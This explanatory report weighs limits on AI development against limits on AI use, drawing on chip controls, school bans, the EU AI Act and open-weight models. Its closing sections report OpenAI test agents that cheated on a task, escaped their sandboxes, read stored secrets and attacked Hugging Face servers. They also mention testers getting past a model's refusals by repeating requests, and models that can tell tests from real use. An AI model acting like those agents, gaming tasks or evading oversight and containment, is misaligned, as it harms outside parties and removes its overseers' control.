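# Should AI development itself be constrained, beyond restrictions on particular uses?

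## How does limiting AI development differ from limiting AI use?

A use restriction governs what people or organisations may do with an existing artificial intelligence (AI) system. For example, a teacher might bar chatbots from an exam, or a legislature might make it a crime to publish a faked intimate image of a real person. A development constraint governs who may build AI systems, how and where they may build them, and whether anyone may build certain systems at all. Export limits on advanced computer chips are a development constraint, and a ban on training models above a certain size would be another.

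Governments have relied on limits on use and limits on development to different degrees. In 2022, Britain chose to regulate uses of AI through existing regulators, rather than regulate the technology or its infrastructure (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). The European Union regulates uses and also places duties on the companies that build the most advanced models.

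Choosing between limiting development and limiting use is hardest for general-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. A lawmaker worried about face recognition at football grounds can write a rule for that use. But a model that can write software, draft letters and answer questions about chemistry has too many possible uses to list in advance. Specialists call the most capable general-purpose models at any given time frontier models, and most proposals to constrain development concern them.

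### How a model reaches its users

AI development begins with specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Researchers call this resource compute and measure it in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and they rely on a few suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). Chip companies choose their customers within government limits. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI development, covers the rules possible at this stage: caps on how many chips companies make or sell, export restrictions, licences, and identity checks on buyers.

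The chips are in data centres, which need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Some data centres belong to AI developers, others to cloud companies that rent out computing power. Building one on a given site requires permission from public authorities. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of rules for running models, describes proposals that would require cloud companies to verify their customers' identity and keep records, much as banks must to prevent money laundering.

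Training is the computation that produces the model. Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which contain a very large set of numbers called weights. Training software feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training refines the model with more specialised data and feedback on its answers. The developer controls all of this, even when it rents the chips. A government could require developers to use certain safety methods or keep dangerous material out of the data. It could also attach duties to any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation,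 known as a compute threshold.

Developers test the model as they refine it, sometimes with outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. A law can require developers to run such tests or share the results, or forbid release until a model passes. The United States has kept to a voluntary approach. The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026) directed agencies to design a scheme in which developers may give the government access to models with advanced hacking capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

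AI companies often use a model in their own business before any customer has access to it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Outsiders have little way of knowing when this happens, so rules on internal deployment are mostly reporting requirements.

A developer can release a model to outside users in two ways. The first is to offer it as a service, usually wrapped in other software such as a chat window and filters for harmful content. The weights stay on computers the company controls, and users send requests over the internet. The company can log those requests, refuse some, close accounts or withdraw the model. The second is to publish the weights. Anyone can then download, run and alter the resulting open-weight model without sending any data back.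 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* credits such models with benefits including privacy, low cost and safety research that needs access to the weights. But once the weights are published, the developer can no longer monitor users, repair safeguards or recall the copies.

After release, control passes to a much larger group of institutions. Schools and employers set rules for their own students and staff, regulators apply the laws of their sectors, and police and courts deal with crimes.

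### Training takes thousands of chips, running takes a few

Running a finished model to get answers or actions from it is called inference, and it needs far less hardware than training. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while a cluster of a few GPUs can run a copy. A company that serves millions of customers still needs large data centres because it runs many copies at once. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, roughly the capacity of an ordinary portable drive.

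Limiting development and limiting use are very different jobs for a regulator. A frontier training run takes weeks at a large site that uses a lot of power, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Copies of a finished model can run in far more places, for as long as anyone keeps the weights. A government can't easily ensure that a model is deleted, because training leaves copies of the weights across many chips and saved checkpoints, and nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development, concludes from this that preventing the training of a dangerous model is much easier than containing one afterwards.

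Limiting development also raises fewer privacy concerns than limiting use. Supervising training means watching a small number of companies, whereas supervising inference, the running of a trained model, may require looking at what individual people ask their chatbots. *Beyond Training* treats this difference as one of the main obstacles to regulating inference.

This contrast depends on current technology and could weaken. Developers have recently gained a lot of capability from "reasoning" systems, which use more computation when they run because they work through intermediate steps before answering. Some of what a model can do therefore depends on how long someone runs it, and a limit on training alone would not restrict that. Barnett replies that heavy use of this sort may itself need clusters large enough to monitor.

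### A worked example: a model that finds software flaws

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The same skill can help defenders repair their systems or intruders break into them. AISI tested the model that month and found that, when told to and given network access, it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. One exercise simulated a 32-step break-in at a company, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos'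 hacking powers* (2026). The simulated network had no active defenders, so real targets may be harder.

Suppose a government wants to keep such a model from helping criminals. A chip rule could block or delay a particular country's or company's access to the hardware needed to train one. But the same chips also train models for medicine and translation, and the rule does little about a model that already exists, since a few chips are enough to run it. A county can do even less by refusing a building permit, because the developer can train the same model in the next county.

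A training rule that forbids companies to teach models to hack looks more direct than a limit on use, but models may also gain the skill from their general ability with software. Anthropic calls the model's strength in cybersecurity "a direct result of that broader capability" in understanding and changing complex software. If that is right, removing lessons on hacking from the training data would probably leave much of the skill in place. A cap on general coding ability would reduce the skill, but it would also weaken the programming help that most customers want.

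A pre-release test can change who gets a model, although the model already exists by then. Anthropic did not make Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to roughly 50 organisations so that they could repair their software first, and by June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic made this decision itself, and it did not bind other developers. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same 32-step exercise in 2 of 10 attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which could cause tests to miss a dangerous ability.

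A company that offers a model as a service can set terms of service, check who its customers are, and block suspicious requests. Since October 2026, Anthropic has sorted qualifying security professionals into three tiers of access, with fewer automatic blocks for those it has vetted. These controls don't apply to open-weight models. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. AISI cautioned that these results do not predict how soon open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview made.

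An employer's policy works on a smaller scale. A bank can let only named staff run the model, only on the bank's own code, and keep a log. These rules guard against carelessness and some insider abuse, but not against an outside intruder, who isn't bound by them. Criminal law covers the intruder, whichever model was used and however it was obtained, and the White House order made AI-aided break-ins a priority for federal prosecutors. But apart from deterring crime, prosecution works only after someone has broken the law, and it requires a suspect whom prosecutors can identify and bring to court.

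### A scale of constraint

The options range from a rule for a single classroom to a worldwide ban. The table orders them by how much each limits AI development.

| Step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local rules on use | An organisation limits what its own members do with AI | A bank lets only named staff run a flaw-finding model |
| Laws on use | The state forbids certain uses, or sets conditions on them | Computer-crime law punishes break-ins, with or without AI |
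| Duties on developers | Companies may build, but must test, report on or secure their models | A developer must report how it manages the risks of internal use |
| Licences | Companies may build or release a model only with permission | An agency must approve a frontier model before release |
| Limits on place | Authorities keep development away from certain sites or countries | A county refuses data centres; a state restricts chip exports |
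| Slowdown or pause | Authorities cap the pace or scale of development, or halt it for a time | No training above a set amount of compute until a condition is met |
| Permanent ban | Nobody may build a defined class of AI, with no end date | A treaty prohibits superintelligence, AI far beyond humans at nearly all cognitive tasks |

A government can combine several of these measures, and those further down the table are not always more burdensome. In June 2026 the US administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order restricted only certain users, but Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all its customers (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). A duty to file a summary every three months would have burdened the company far less.

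The boundaries between the steps are also not sharp. The June executive order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting review scheme a "de facto" licensing system. By mid-October the government had not published the framework, so it was unclear which models the scheme covered.

### Where use and development overlap

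Many organisations that use a model also change it. A hospital might fine-tune a general-purpose model, which means training it further, on X-ray images. The hospital is a customer of the original developer, but it is also training a model, because fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights. A law that puts the same duties on everyone who trains a model would burden thousands of such organisations, but exempting all fine-tuning would also exempt someone who uses it to strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model. *Beyond Training* cites the view that duties on the original developers, and voluntary guidance for those who adapt their models, should come before direct regulation of the adapters.

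Distillation also makes use and development hard to separate. In this technique, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Collecting those answers is ordinary use of the teacher. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A company's terms of service, which normally limit use, can therefore limit development as well.

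Publishing weights is hard to classify for a different reason. A ban would apply to the developer, which could still build the model. It would mainly affect everyone else, because they couldn't run the model on their own machines or build on it.

The most consequential overlap between AI development and use is internal deployment, because companies increasingly use their models for AI research, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described Claude as taking an active part in designing the next Claude. An engineer who asks a model to write training code is using an existing system and developing a new one at the same time. The model may also be less restricted than the public version, since companies keep "helpful-only" variants that comply with any request.

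Existing law covers companies' internal use of AI unevenly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of internal deployment, found that in most of the legal texts it examined, the word "deploy" could cover more than public release. Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026 and found that the EU's AI Act appears to apply when a company puts a system into service for its own use, unless the system serves only scientific research. California and New York require developers to summarise the risks of internal use every quarter, but do not define how "extensively" a company must use a model before this duty begins. A bill then before the US Congress would have enforced its requirements only when a company released a system to others, regardless of how capable its internal models were.

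## What do schools and employers achieve by limiting AI use?

A school may forbid chatbots so that students think for themselves, and a chip maker may do so to keep its designs secret. Each organisation makes these rules ad hoc, for its own members and its own reasons, and another school or company may decide the opposite.

### Two early bans

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Los Angeles schools blocked it the following month, and New York City, the largest school district in the US, did so in January 2023. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) recounts that Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon followed. New York was worried about cheating, according to Education Week (2023), and about safety and accuracy, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After 'Knee-Jerk' Ban* (2023). New York's block covered only the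 district's own devices and networks. Any school could ask for access to ChatGPT, as it could for other restricted sites such as YouTube and Netflix.

Four months later the head of the school system, David Banks, changed course. Banks (2023), in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what the technology could do for students, who would need to understand it at work. Some teachers were already using it. At a middle school in Queens, students asked ChatGPT questions and then researched whether its answers were right. Banks gave no figures on cheating before or after the block, so the city's change of mind about the value of AI doesn't show that the block failed.

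Samsung had a narrower aim, which was to keep company information off other companies' servers. In spring 2023 it learned that engineers had pasted internal source code into ChatGPT, which put the code where Samsung could not easily retrieve or delete it. In May, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had barred staff from using ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices and internal networks. Staff could still use them on their own devices, but not with company information.

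Samsung's limit on use went along with more AI development. In November 2023 the company presented Gauss, a set of models it had built partly for its own staff. By then OpenAI had begun selling a business version of ChatGPT for companies that shared Samsung's worry. It promised not to train on these customers' data.

### School rules in 2026

New York has since moved back toward restricting AI. In March 2026 the district proposed a traffic-light system that would have left most decisions about student use to individual teachers. Parents objected strongly, and the new chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark". In September the city announced a one-year pause on students' use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) from classes for two-year-olds up to eighth grade. The NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students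 First* (2026) put the number of students affected at nearly 600,000, about two-thirds of the total.

New York City's high schools have more freedom to use AI. Up to 50,000 students may take part in trials of five products, most of them for less than an hour a week and all under a trained teacher's supervision. Students with disabilities keep their assistive technology. Staff may use AI to plan lessons, but not to grade work or decide which students move up a year, according to the school system's *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

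The one-year moratorium in Los Angeles covers a wider age range, including all of the district's roughly 378,000 students, but its method is less strict. It applies only to the district's devices, where software now blocks generative AI tools. *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026) reported that the decision surprised even the school board. Most other American districts have avoided bans.

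A school that wants to keep AI out must first identify which of its tools include it, which is difficult because suppliers now build AI into software that schools already use. Days before term began, New York had not specified which tools its moratorium covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026). In August 2026 Google switched on its Gemini chatbot for many school students who use Google Classroom, its service for setting and collecting work. After an outcry, Google said in November that Gemini would stay off until a school's administrators turned it on. But ABC News' *Google will cut off search access for students* (2026) reported that a school that opts out of the AI tools will also lose Google Search on its student accounts. On 1 December parents from eight states asked a federal court to order Google to remove Gemini from its education products, according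 to Semblen's *Google ties student Search access to AI tools* (2026).

The best evidence on whether students learn more without AI comes from an experiment rather than from the bans. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) studied nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom could use GPT-4, then a leading model, while practising mathematics. Those with an ordinary chat version scored 48% higher in practice than students without AI, but 17% lower in a later exam in which nobody could use AI. A second version, which gave teacher-prepared hints instead of answers, largely removed the harm. The result supports New York's worry about unsupervised chatbots, but it also supports the supervised trials more than a complete ban.

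New York may not learn much from its moratorium. A panel of students, teachers, parents and outside experts will report in April 2027, but every class up to eighth grade stopped using AI at the same time, so the city has no comparison group of its own in those grades. Campaigners who welcomed the policy complained that it lacked measures for judging the tools.

### Exams, courts and journals

Limits on AI use are easiest to enforce in an exam hall, where candidates hand in their phones and an invigilator watches them write. They are harder to enforce for coursework done at home. The Joint Council for Qualifications, which sets common rules for Britain's main exam boards, treats it as malpractice to submit AI-written work as one's own, but enforcing this rule depends on a teacher noticing.

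Unlike teachers, courts can often check finished work without knowing how someone produced it. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Opposing lawyers had been unable to find the cases. Some judges have since required lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that they have checked its output, although lawyers already had a duty to cite real cases.

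Scientific journals have also moved from banning AI towards holding authors responsible for how they use it. *Science* banned AI-generated text in January 2023, but by the end of that year it allowed authors to use AI tools if they disclosed it. Authors are accountable for every error, whether or not they use AI.

### Do people follow the rules?

Employers are making rules for something many of their staff already do. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found that 45% of American workers use AI for work at least monthly. Its survey also included self-employed and gig workers, and its results are reasonably consistent with Gallup's.

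Only 26% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for bringing AI into its work. Many people are probably deciding for themselves what is acceptable, although an employer without such a plan may still forbid some uses. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they now spend less time searching and writing, which gives them a reason to keep using AI.

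The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Almost half of the employees who used AI admitted to using it in ways that broke company policy, such as putting sensitive information into public tools. More than half said they had hidden their use or presented AI's work as their own. People tend to under-report their own misconduct, so the true shares may be higher.

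Few researchers have compared similar places with and without a ban. The nearest case is Italy, where the data-protection authority had ChatGPT taken offline nationwide for about four weeks in spring 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found a significant rise in Italians' use of tools that get around internet blocks. The effect on work is less clear. Kreitmeir and Raschky first found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Their later, larger analysis found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT. Unlike a national regulator, an employer can dismiss people who evade its rules, but its filter covers only the office network.

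Schools and universities have hoped that software could detect AI-written text, but early detectors were poor. OpenAI's tool, released in January 2023, caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, and the company withdrew it within six months. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on essays people had written for an English-language test. On average, the detectors labelled about 61% of these essays as AI-written.

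Even a small error rate matters when most students are honest. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays come from a chatbot and a detector catches 90 of them. If it flags 1% of the 900 honest essays, then 9 of the 99 accused students are innocent. With the 9% error rate of OpenAI's tool, 81 of the 171 accused would be innocent, or almost half. Vanderbilt University made a similar calculation in 2023 and switched off its detector. The supplier claimed a 1% error rate, which would have meant about 750 false accusations among the 75,000 papers Vanderbilt had checked the year before.

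Detectors have improved since then. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that the best commercial product made almost no mistakes on longer passages. But these tools detect AI-written prose, so a teacher still can't use them to find out whether a student got the argument from a chatbot and then wrote the text themselves.

Human markers are bad at spotting AI-written work without such help. Scarfe and colleagues (2024) secretly submitted AI-written answers to take-home psychology exams at the University of Reading under the names of 33 invented students. Markers missed 94% of the AI-written answers and on average gave them higher grades than real students received. AI models have since become much better at writing.

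### When the supplier sets the limit

A company that sells AI can also restrict its use through contract terms. Anthropic tried this with the US Defense Department (the Pentagon) after signing a $200 million contract with it in July 2025. The company sought assurances that nobody would use its model Claude for mass surveillance within the US or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The label restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work.

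The Pentagon had relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. The judge considered it retaliation for Anthropic's constitutionally protected speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority also accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of the danger.

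On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that the secretary skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026).

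Winning in court would clear Anthropic's name with other defence contractors, but it would not make the Pentagon accept the two conditions. Anthropic risked losing a large customer by insisting on them. A supplier can refuse to sell, but the customer can then go to another supplier or build a model itself. If the September ruling stands, other companies will also have to consider that they may lose more than one contract in a dispute over terms.

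### What a local rule can reach

Local limits work best when an organisation controls the setting or can check the result. A supervised exam measures what a student can do alone, whatever the student uses at home. A company can keep most of its code away from outside servers by blocking AI sites and giving staff an approved tool. Courts can uphold professional standards by punishing false citations. Rules about how people write at home, or on their own phones, depend mostly on people's honesty.

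There is a good case for starting with such rules. A school district can adopt one in days, without first settling whether AI is dangerous in general, and can drop it as quickly. New York's first block lasted about four months. A mistake harms one organisation's members rather than a whole country. Different rules in different places could also show which ones work, if someone measures the results, which New York didn't do in 2023. The burden is usually small, though Google's terms show that a supplier can increase it.

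These rules have little effect on what companies build. The students covered by the New York and Los Angeles moratoriums equal less than 1% of the 150 million students and teachers who Google says use Classroom worldwide. Pressure from schools did change Gemini's default setting, and worries like Samsung's helped create a market for more private products. In both cases, customers changed the terms on which they got AI, but the companies kept training more capable models.

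The rules also don't bind anyone outside the organisation, such as an intruder who uses a flaw-finding model to attack a bank. Even members of the organisation can often get around them. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, points out that students who can't open a chatbot on a school laptop can open one on their own device at home.

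## Are laws on AI use enough?

A national law on AI use also binds people who aren't covered by a school's or an employer's rules. Some opponents of limits on AI development think such laws are enough. They think governments should punish people who do harm with AI and set conditions on the riskiest uses, but should not regulate the development of models.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, has urged American lawmakers to focus on "how AI is used, not how AI is built" (Perault, 2025, *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*). Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made much the same argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), responding to a proposal to license the most advanced models. John deVadoss has argued in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum for rules that apply to uses of AI and grow stricter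 with the risk. The case for regulating use rather than development rests on several arguments, some stronger than others.

### The case for leaving models alone

Whether an AI system does harm often depends on who is using it and why. The US Federal Trade Commission bans fake product reviews. A request for a model to praise a toaster can look the same whether it comes from a satisfied owner or from a spammer who wants 500 such reviews. The spammer's conduct makes the text harmful, so the ban applies to the spammer and not to the model's maker. Howard argues more generally that a model is a mathematical function that turns some numbers into others, and that it affects the world only when someone connects it to a system that can act. Howard concludes that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity".

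Existing law covers much of this conduct. Perault notes that laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade contain no exception for AI, and that murder is a crime whatever the weapon. Prosecutors may need technical training and agencies may need to share information, but neither requires a new law on models. Laws about outcomes can also continue to apply as technology changes. Tech Policy Press gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Congress passed it in 1996, before algorithms were common in medicine, and it still governs what AI tools may do with patients' data.

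However, punishment after the fact is known to be a weak deterrent for people and companies that have nothing to lose or cannot pay for the damage. A firm with $50 million in assets faces the same maximum loss whether it causes $50 million of harm or $50 billion, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the larger disaster.

Perault also argues that rules on models would protect large companies from competition, because a start-up can't put dozens of lawyers on compliance as a big developer can. Open research could suffer too. Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), warned that if the law made developers liable for misuse of general-purpose tools, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create them. This is a good argument against broad duties on everyone who trains a model, but a weaker one against a rule that covers only the largest training runs. Howard estimated that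 GPT-4 cost around $100 million to train, and a company that can spend that much on one model can afford lawyers.

A rule on AI development needs a threshold to decide which models it covers, and that threshold may soon be out of date. Perault objects to laws that sort models by the mathematics used to create them. As methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given ability, and reasoning systems gain some of their ability while running. A computation threshold that covers the right models this year may therefore miss dangerous ones in two years. A law against fraud doesn't have this problem, but a list of forbidden uses does, as European lawmakers have found.

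The historical analogy is less convincing. Perault observes that lawmakers never regulated how people make hammers, and that the internet flourished because they left its basic protocols alone and regulated the websites and browsers built on them. But governments do regulate how companies make cars, aircraft and medicines, because a defect can injure people even when nobody has broken the law. A hammer also does nothing until someone picks it up, whereas AI companies now sell agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision and can take steps their users never asked for.

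### Resilience instead of non-proliferation

If dangerous abilities are going to spread anyway, it may make more sense to prepare for them than to try to contain them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known defenders of this view. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is a separate, superintelligent species. They contrast non-proliferation, which tries to limit who can build or obtain powerful models, with resilience, which tries to make society better at preventing, absorbing and recovering from harm, whichever model was involved.

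Howard's example is a benchtop DNA printer, which someone might use to make part of a dangerous pathogen. Securing every such printer would be a big job, but Howard considers it smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. By the same reasoning, it is better to repair software than to hide the tools that find its flaws, and better to check people's identity before a bank transfer than to try to stop every model from imitating a voice.

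Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) updated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they believe its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. Even if AI designs drugs much faster, clinical trials still take years. They want institutions to reform in the meantime, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

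Kapoor and colleagues object to some restrictions on AI use. They criticise people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed, and cite resistance to self-driving cars and bans on AI legal advice as obstacles to progress. They accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but disagree with people who make slower progress in AI capabilities the main safeguard.

Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview shows how resilience and restriction can work together. The repairs its partners made were a form of resilience, but the partners had a head start on attackers only because Anthropic chose to limit access. If Anthropic had published the weights on the first day, attackers would have had the model as soon as the partners did.

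### What a law on use looks like

The EU's AI Act is the most ambitious attempt to regulate AI by use. It bans some uses, sets conditions on others it classes as high-risk, and requires disclosure for a third group, such as AI-generated content. It leaves most systems alone. A separate chapter places duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official summary, lists nine prohibited practices. They include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. Police may not use live face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies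 that break these bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Software that sorts job applications is a typical high-risk use. Its supplier will have to assess the risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical records, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The employer will have to assign someone competent to oversee it. These duties don't apply if the employer uses the same underlying model to tidy up meeting minutes. The strength of a use law is that the burden falls where someone could lose a job, a loan or a place at university because of a machine's mistake.

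The high-risk rules have been slow to arrive. The Commission proposed them in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and they were due to start in August 2026. European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards on how to comply. By October 2026 they had published one standard, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline. Meanwhile, the EU postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

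Laws on AI use can also be expensive to comply with. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 amendments mostly gave more time without fixing this. A hospital or a small software supplier may have to comply with a use law, while a development rule might cover only a handful of very large companies. Perault's point about small firms therefore counts against some use laws as well.

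### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

A government can act much faster against a single product. Around New Year 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to "undress" women and children in photographs and post the results on the social network X. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January. Within the week, X announced that Grok's account there would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after receiving assurances about safeguards.

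The blocks show that a country without a frontier developer can put pressure on a foreign one. Regulators in Britain, the EU and California were also investigating, so it is hard to say how much the blocks contributed. Determined users could get around them with a virtual private network (VPN), as Italians did when ChatGPT went offline there in 2023.

Grok was also easy to restrict because it ran on computers that xAI controlled, so the company could add a filter for all users within days. No government could have had a filter added to copies of an open-weight image model that people had already downloaded. The EU's new ban has the same limit, because a teenager running a downloaded model at home is much harder to find than a company that sells a "nudification" app.

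### Stolen weights and open releases

Laws on AI use depend on authorities being able to find the user, or a company that controls the user's access. Someone who steals a model's weights escapes the company's monitoring, account closures and refusals. The thief may also be a foreign government, which another country's courts can't easily punish. The theft and any later attack are already crimes, but outlawing them doesn't recover the stolen weights.

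Howard expected thefts of this kind, since spies and criminals already know how to use bribery, blackmail and deception. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. Companies guard their best models far more closely, but in summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing read 956 of the company's stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The agents were trying to cheat on a test, but a hostile intelligence service with the same access might have tried to steal a model.

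Howard draws the opposite conclusion from supporters of development rules. Howard argues that if theft is likely, licensing and secrecy would leave the most powerful models with a few companies and whoever steals from them, while everyone else got restricted versions. Howard would rather give defenders full access too. This is an argument against secrecy, but it doesn't show that laws on use can deal with a thief. A duty to secure the weights would address theft directly, and it would apply to the developer before anyone misused the model.

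Open release produces the same situation lawfully, and it cannot be undone either if someone finds a dangerous ability a month later. The delay before such abilities become public is getting shorter. On hacking tasks, the AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for recent open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them, and an incident in July 2026 is a good example. Safety restrictions on commercial models hindered analysts investigating a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The analysts switched to a Chinese model, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*. The restrictions did not distinguish the analysts from attackers because both needed to work with the same malicious code.

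How much this helps depends on the type of threat. A software company can fix a flaw within days and send the fix to millions of computers. If a model helped someone make a pathogen, hospitals couldn't distribute a vaccine nearly as fast. Open access is easier to justify in fields where defenders can act quickly on what they learn.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The break-in those analysts were investigating is also the best evidence that a model can do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI was testing agents on a hard task inside sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them away from other systems. About 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, tried to cheat by exchanging information on a message board they had improvised. On 11 July, around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face to get the answers. These numbers come from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research,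 two AI safety organisations, as reported in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026).

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories. They did much of this within 13 hours. About 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning that the models pursued their goal in a way OpenAI didn't want.

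OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, a team noticed agents reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided the test could continue. A failure of the message board set off a security response on 5 July, six days before the attack. After the attack, the company took about a week to work out what had happened.

Organisations other than OpenAI have also lost control of tests. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes incidents during internal testing at both companies. At Britain's AI Security Institute, agents took sustained action against real people during a hacking test, after testers had given them internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools.

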